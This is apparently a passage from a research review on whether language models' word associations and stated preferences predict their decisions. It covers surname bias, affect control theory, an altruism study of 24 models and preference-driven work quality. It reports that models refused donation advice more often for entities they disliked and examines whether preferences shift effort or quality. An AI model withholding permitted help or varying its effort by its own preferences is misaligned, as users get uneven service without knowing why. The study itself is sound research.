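The two models with the strongest associations had almost no bias in their decisions. For five of the eight models, the results were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model with a nominally significant preference for elite surnames, and its association was one of the weakest.

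X reports a correlation of 0.20 between association and decision across the models, and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair. With only eight models, the first figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. It also uses raw scores, although the models used the scoring scale very differently, and the standardised differences in the table give a correlation of −0.19. The decisions showed hardly any bias, so even a perfect measure of association would have had trouble predicting it. The more informative result is that associations of 40 to 60 points went with decision effects close to zero.

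The scoring instructions may partly explain this. The main prompts specified how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and Gemini's scores were within 1.4 points of the correct total on average, so surnames could have had little effect. But when X removed the weights, no model showed a significant preference for elite surnames after correction for multiple tests. Qwen did score profiles 3 to 6 points lower when they had any name, a bias that comparing associations would not have revealed.

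The study is limited because its profiles were artificial and X cancelled plans to repeat the tests, including in English, when spending passed a limit set in advance. The associations are also closer to knowledge than to prejudice, because the elite surnames really are concentrated in wealthy parts of Santiago. A model can encode this fact without rating people with those surnames more favourably. When X allowed the answer that a surname was not enough to go on, four of the eight models always gave it.

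The findings of Bai and colleagues and of X are compatible if associations matter most when the facts do not settle a decision. Suppose a model chooses between two candidates, and the probability that it picks the first is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(q+a)}},$$

where $q$ is the first candidate's advantage in qualifications and $a$ the advantage that comes from associations with the name. If the candidates are equally qualified and $a$ is 0.5, the first candidate's chance rises from 50% to 62%. If the first is much better qualified ($q=3$), the same association raises it only from 95% to 97%. A test with obvious winners will therefore find little discrimination even in a model that would discriminate in close cases.

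This can't be the whole explanation, because X's models scored each profile separately, and a name that influenced the models should have shifted the scores of strong and weak candidates alike. The prompts also differed in many other ways, and the models were about two years newer. A better comparison would use the same models and names throughout and vary only how much relevant information the prompt contains and whether the model chooses between candidates or scores them one at a time.

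Some biases may also not come from any earlier association. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can form new biases as they explore. A score taken before the exploration could not predict those biases.

### Potency and activity as predictors

None of these studies measures a group's evaluation, potency and activity together and then tests which of them predicts a model's decisions. It is therefore unclear whether adding potency or activity would predict those decisions better than evaluation alone, though some of the results suggest it might.

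In Bai and colleagues' study, the models did not on average associate Asian or Hispanic names with unpleasant words, yet their hiring decisions still put people with those names at a disadvantage, and GPT-4 tended to recommend them for lower-status jobs. An evaluation score would not have shown this bias, but a potency score might have, because the difference between an executive and a secretary has more to do with power than with goodness. However, the association scores for names were unstable. In the preprint, GPT-4's score for Hispanic names was 0.89 in a pilot study and about 0 a few months later, so the mismatch between scores and decisions could also be a measurement problem.

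The gender and power stereotype comes closest to a test of potency. Models tended to match women's names with powerless words and to choose men as leaders. But the decision used nearly the same words as the association test, and the analysis did not control for evaluation. X's status scores, which are also related to potency, predicted almost nothing, but evaluation might have predicted little in that task too.

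In the dialect study, GPT-2's associations with African American English included *lazy*, while GPT-4's included *aggressive* and *loud*. All three words are unfavourable, but *lazy* is low in activity and the other two are high. An employer might reject someone who seems lazy, and a jury might be more willing to convict someone who seems aggressive. If models behave similarly, activity would help predict which decisions go against a speaker, even when favourability is the same.

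A direct test would fit two equations to the same decisions. The first would use only the difference in evaluation between two groups, $\Delta E$, and the second would add potency and activity:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_E\,\Delta E+\beta_P\,\Delta P+\beta_A\,\Delta A.$$

The $P$ on the left is the probability that the model chooses a member of the first group, and $\Delta P$ is the difference in potency. Adding predictors always improves the fit to the data used to estimate the equation, so the comparison should use held-out groups and decisions.

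The choice of decision tasks matters as much as the statistics. If every task is about who deserves something good, evaluation will probably account for most of the results. The tasks should include some for which the dimensions predict different choices, such as choosing a leader and choosing someone to receive help.

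## Affect control theory and the prediction of choices

Evaluation, potency and activity scores describe what a concept connotes, but they alone don't predict what anyone will do. The American sociologist David Heise developed affect control theory, which uses these scores to predict behaviour. Its central idea is that people try to keep events consistent with how they already feel about the person acting, the act and the person it affects. For example, most people think of doctors as good and powerful, so they expect doctors to do good and powerful things, and people in that role tend to do them.

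### Settled and momentary profiles

The theory treats an event as an actor, a behaviour and an object, such as a professor advising a student. Each has a settled profile, the EPA ratings that people give it out of context. An event can create a different, momentary profile. In *Affect Control Processes*, Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali (2013) give the example of a professor who yells at a student. To most observers, this professor seems much less good, slightly less powerful and more active than professors in general.

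Deflection measures how far the momentary profiles are from the settled ones:

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{9}(f_i-\tau_i)^2$$

The nine $f_i$ are the settled ratings of the actor, the behaviour and the object on evaluation, potency and activity, and the $\tau_i$ are the momentary ones. Researchers usually weight the nine terms equally, but some versions give them different weights.

According to the theory, people find events with high deflection unlikely and choose actions that keep deflection low. When a high-deflection event happens, they can act to repair the impression, as when the professor apologises, or change their minds about who the people involved are.

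Researchers look up the settled ratings in dictionaries, which contain survey averages for a few thousand words on scales from −4.3 to 4.3. Hoey and colleagues report that a few dozen respondents are enough for very stable averages. The web page *ACT-related R Packages* describes a repository, actdata, that holds all the public dictionaries in a standard form. The momentary ratings come from equations, which researchers estimate from people's ratings of the actor, behaviour and object in a few hundred example events.

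As evidence that people keep deflection low, Hoey and colleagues cite studies of what mock leaders said in a simulated business game, of body language between pairs of people, and of who speaks next in small groups.

### A doctor and a patient

Hoey and MacKinnon (2019), in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, give ratings from a 2015 survey of 1,742 people in the United States.

| Concept | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
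|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Patient | 0.6 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Harass | −3.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Inject with medicine | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

The full calculation needs nine equations, one for each momentary rating. Mostafavi and Porter (2021), in *How emoji and word embedding helps to unveil emotional transitions*, print one of them with all its coefficients:

$$\begin{aligned}\tau={}&-0.26+0.41A_e+0.42B_e+0.03O_e+0.06O_p-0.02B_p-0.10B_a\\&+0.05A_eB_e+0.03A_eO_p-0.05B_eO_p-0.05B_pO_e+0.12B_eO_e\\&+0.03A_eB_eO_e-0.02A_eB_eO_p\end{aligned}$$

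$A$, $B$ and $O$ are the actor, behaviour and object, and the subscripts mark evaluation, potency and activity. The result is almost certainly the actor's evaluation, although Mostafavi and Porter label it as the actor's activity. The largest coefficients are on the evaluations of the actor and the behaviour, and the actor's settled activity doesn't appear.

If the doctor harasses the patient, the constant contributes −0.26 to the doctor's new evaluation, the doctor's own goodness 1.11 and the badness of harassing −1.26. The other single ratings contribute −0.24, and the products of ratings contribute −1.37, partly because harming someone weak makes the actor seem worse than harming someone strong. The total is about −2.03, which is 4.73 below the doctor's settled value of 2.7. Squaring this difference adds 22.4 to the deflection. If the doctor injects the patient with medicine, the same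 equation gives 1.34, and the squared difference is only 1.9.

For comparison, the documentation of *inteRact*, a software package for such calculations, lists ten randomly generated events with total deflections from 0.99 to 22.8. The fall in the doctor's evaluation alone contributes almost as much as all nine terms combined for the event with the highest total. The figures for the doctor are illustrative, because the equation and the ratings come from different publications.

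Observers who see the doctor harass the patient may decide that this person is not really a doctor. Hoey and MacKinnon calculate that the best-fitting identity for this behaviour has a profile of (−4.3, 1.4, 1.7), and the closest label in the dictionary is *rapist*.

The ten events also suggest that deflection is only a rough guide to plausibility. The event "a street musician glorifies a mugger" has a deflection of only 1.86, while "an artist likes a newcomer" has one of 12.2. The highest deflection belongs to "a chaplain chastises a scoundrel", although this is more or less part of a chaplain's job. Deflection depends only on whether the feelings fit together, but people's expectations also depend on what they know about chaplains.

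### An untested prediction for language models

Apparently no one has published a test of whether deflection predicts a language model's choices or which events it treats as plausible. Researchers have used the theory as a component in artificial agents. *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Neural Dialogue Systems using Affect Control Theory* (Asghar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that converts a user's sentence into an EPA profile, uses the theory's equations to calculate the profile of a suitable response, and has a neural network write a sentence to match. *EmoACT* (2025) uses the theory to generate the emotions that a robot or other agent should display. The designers built the theory into both systems, so the systems' behaviour isn't evidence of whether an ordinary language model follows it.

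The two predictions need separate tests, because a model might rate an event as plausible without choosing to bring it about. To test plausibility, researchers could have a model rate several hundred events and check whether its ratings fall as deflection rises. This is the expected result, because *Friend or Foe* (2021) describes high deflection as a sign that an event is unlikely. The analysis should control for word frequency and for how often the words occur together, since pairs like *doctor* and *patient* appear together in many texts.

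To test whether affect control theory predicts a model's choices, researchers could give the model a role, a person to act toward and a list of possible actions. Unpleasant roles would be the most informative. A model that simply prefers good actions should choose kind ones in any role, but the theory predicts that a model playing a bully will choose a cruel action, because a kind one would clash with the settled profile of *bully*. The model could also choose a cruel action because its training data contains many stories about bullies, so the list should include unusual actions that are unlikely to appear in those stories.

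Both tests also depend on whose ratings they use. Human dictionaries record people's feelings, but a model's own ratings tend to be too extreme, and they combine evaluation and potency differently from people's. If every difference between settled and momentary ratings were 1.5 times as large, deflection would be 2.25 times as large. That alone wouldn't change how events rank by deflection, but combining the dimensions differently could. The equations may not apply to models, but researchers could avoid them by asking the model directly how good, powerful and active a doctor seems after harassing a patient.

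### Altruism in 24 models

The closest existing evidence is about a simpler link, between a model's associations with generosity and how generously it chooses. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) gave 24 models from nine providers an association test, a set of forced choices and a questionnaire about themselves.

In the association test, models sorted 32 words into "self-interest" and "other-interest". Half the words were positive, such as *generous* and *caring*, and half were negative, such as *greedy* and *cruel*. The scoring was the same as in the test for Straattaal, with 1 as the most altruistic result. Each model took the test 30 times.

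For the forced choices, Andric wrote 17 scenarios and presented each three times. In one, a friend has \$100 and can either keep or donate all of it. In another, a friend can relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move. In a third, a friend can wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger. The models had to advise the friend by answering only "A" or "B". An earlier version included a balanced option, and every model chose it every time.

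The questionnaire had 15 statements, which the models rated from 1 to 7. One was about often suggesting that users donate spare money. Andric reversed the scores for three statements that described selfish attitudes and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 100%.

| Measure | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association score | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Altruistic choices | 65.6% | 47.9% | 85.4% |
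| Self-report | 77.5% | 45.2% | 92.2% |

Association scores did not significantly predict choices across the 24 models (correlation 0.22, 95% interval −0.19 to 0.57). Self-report had a slightly stronger correlation with choices, at 0.36, but its interval also included zero (−0.04 to 0.66). Andric concludes that models know altruism is good, claim to be altruistic and then act less altruistically than they claim. The self-report score was more than 5 points above the share of altruistic choices in 18 of the 24 models.

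The 12-point gap between claims and actions is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. An average rating of 5.65 out of 7 becomes 77.5% after rescaling, but that isn't a prediction that the model would choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. Andric could have made the gap larger or smaller by changing how much sacrifice the altruistic options required. Some choices also involve more than altruism. Advising a friend to wait for help instead of swimming out to a drowning stranger may be sensible rather than selfish. It would be fairer to compare each model's choices with its predictions of its own answers to the same kind of scenario, which is close to what Andric recommends for future evaluations.

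The words in the association test include *altruistic*, *selfless*, *selfish* and *self-serving*, so a model can get a high score from their meanings alone. Andric accepts that the test measures the meanings of words rather than unconscious attitudes. Using pleasant and unpleasant words unrelated to generosity, such as *sunny* and *rotten*, would better measure whether a model associates helping others with good things.

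### Ceiling effects and unreliable scores

The sorting task was so easy that ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9. When many scores are close to the maximum, the test can't show which of those models has the stronger association, and there is little variation to correlate with other measures.

The two lowest scores stand out from the rest. They belong to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models with public weights that both made fewer altruistic choices than average. Without these two models, the correlation based on Andric's published scores falls from 0.22 to about −0.02. The study therefore provides almost no evidence of a positive relationship among the other 22 models, but it was also unlikely to detect one if it existed.

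Measurement error makes a relationship harder to find. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences instead of error. If two measures have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, and their errors are unrelated, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_xR_y}.$$

A true correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 would appear as 0.6 × √0.35, or about 0.35. Statisticians call this attenuation.

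Andric doesn't report reliabilities, but we can roughly estimate one for the forced choices from the results. If each model's roughly 50 answers were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 6.7 percentage points between models with the same underlying tendency. The actual standard deviation was 8.8. Because variances add, the reliability would be (8.8² − 6.7²)/8.8², or 0.42. The true figure for these 17 scenarios could be higher, because Andric used a setting that makes repeated answers similar. But 17 scenarios are a small sample of altruistic choices, and another 17 might rank the models differently.

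If the reliabilities were 0.7 and 0.5, the interval from −0.19 to 0.57 would correspond to true correlations from about −0.32 to 0.96. The study therefore can't distinguish between no relationship and a very strong one. It does show that this association test is little use in practice for choosing the more altruistic of two models, because anyone using it would have to rely on the same imprecise scores.

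### Comparing options and comparing models

In the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, readings from the model's activations correlated at 0.71 with its preferences among 64 activities. This is compatible with Andric's result, which is about which models choose altruistically more often rather than which options a single model prefers. Here are invented scores for three models and three options, with the association score first and the percentage of times the model chooses the option second.

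| Model | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 20% | 3, 50% | 5, 80% | 3, 50% |
| B | 2, 15% | 4, 45% | 6, 75% | 4, 45% |
| C | 3, 20% | 5, 50% | 7, 80% | 5, 50% |

The association score predicts the choices perfectly within each model, but the correlation across the models' averages is zero. Model C makes the same choices as model A but has higher association scores for every option, perhaps because it gives higher numbers for everything. Such differences cancel out when researchers compare options within one model, but not when they compare models.

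Preferences also tend to vary more between options than between models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured which kinds of question 20 models preferred to answer. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds was typically more than 600 Elo points, enough for the model to choose the favourite 97% of the time. The models largely agreed on the order, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79 between pairs. Nearly all ranked leisure questions first, and they ranked making ethical judgements and recommending products low.

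Attenuation then lowers the correlation across models much more than the correlation across options. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 in both comparisons, and every score has an error with a standard deviation of 2. If options differ with a standard deviation of 10, both measures have a reliability of 100/104, or 0.96, and the observed correlation is 0.58. If models differ with a standard deviation of only 1, the reliability is 1/5, or 0.2, and the observed correlation is 0.12.

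The agreement between models also makes a correlation between one model's association scores and its choices less impressive than it looks. If most models rank the options alike, one model's scores will predict another's choices quite well. Researchers should therefore check whether a model's own scores predict its choices better than other models' scores do. If they don't, the correlation may only reflect that nearly every model prefers helping someone to harming them.

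### From preferences to the quality of work

Even within one model, measured preferences predict some behaviours better than others. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models from two developers compare 72 entities in pairs, then asked them in separate conversations which of two entities a user should donate to. Within each model, preferences and donation advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Because the conversations were separate, the first answers couldn't influence the later ones, which may have happened in the study by Bai and colleagues. But recommending a donation is very similar to stating a preference.

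All five models also refused to give donation advice more often when it involved entities they liked less, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user who asked about a disliked entity would be less likely to get an answer and would have no way of knowing why.

The models' preferences predicted the quality of their work much less well. When Slama and colleagues told five models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity, two were more accurate for entities they preferred, by less than 1 percentage point. One was less accurate for preferred entities, and two showed no significant relationship. On harder tasks involving web searches or computer security, the researchers found no significant effect, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

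Zhou and Ackerman (2026) provide a stronger test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then entered a competition with essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or one that it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (interval 48.7 to 53.6%).

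This result is convincing because the same procedure could detect other effects. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to make a strong effort, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. When the prize would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the resulting work to work done without such a prize only 40.5% of the time. So the models could change the quality of their writing, and the judges could notice the change, but the rankings didn't predict when it would happen.

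Other behaviours may be more sensitive. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that the recipient of a donation affects how long models persist in the task that leads to it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict the outcomes of their choices in the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would keep for itself. The size of the error for the partner's earnings and the effect on the environment varied by game and model.

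### The sample and design a fair test needs

The number of models needed depends on how reliable the measures are. Suppose the true correlation across models is 0.6, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, they need about 60 models, and a study with 24 models has only about a 40% chance of detecting the correlation. If both reliabilities are 0.9, about 25 models are enough. A sample with many models from the same developer has to be larger.

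Better measures are usually easier to obtain than more models. Raising a reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about nine times as many comparable items, or 153 scenarios instead of 17. More items won't help an association test on which most models score near the maximum, so researchers should first run a pilot and replace the easy words. They should also vary the sacrifice each altruistic choice requires, from a few minutes to a large sum of money, so that the models' answers differ. They can check reliability by splitting the items in half and seeing whether both halves rank the models in the same order.

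If every model scores and chooses among the same options, one analysis can answer both questions:

$$y_{mi}=\beta_0+\beta_W(x_{mi}-\bar x_m)+\beta_B\,\bar x_m+u_m+v_i+\varepsilon_{mi}$$

Here $y_{mi}$ is how often model $m$ chooses option $i$, $x_{mi}$ is its association score for that option, and $\bar x_m$ is its average score. The coefficient $\beta_W$ measures whether a model more often chooses options it scores above its average, and $\beta_B$ measures whether models with higher averages choose differently. The term $u_m$ covers a model's other general tendencies, $v_i$ covers whatever makes all models more or less likely to choose an option, and $\varepsilon_{mi}$ is error. Hundreds of options can give a precise estimate of $\beta_W$ even with few models, but a precise estimate of $\beta_B$ requires many models.

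To test affect control theory, $x_{mi}$ would be the deflection of each possible action, and the results would be compared with those of an analysis that uses only how good the action is. Unless deflection predicts held-out choices better than goodness does, the extra dimensions and equations add nothing. The scores and choices should come from separate conversations and share no wording. The study should also include something known to change the behaviour, as Zhou and Ackerman did with their appeal for effort. Otherwise, a null result could mean that the task was insensitive.
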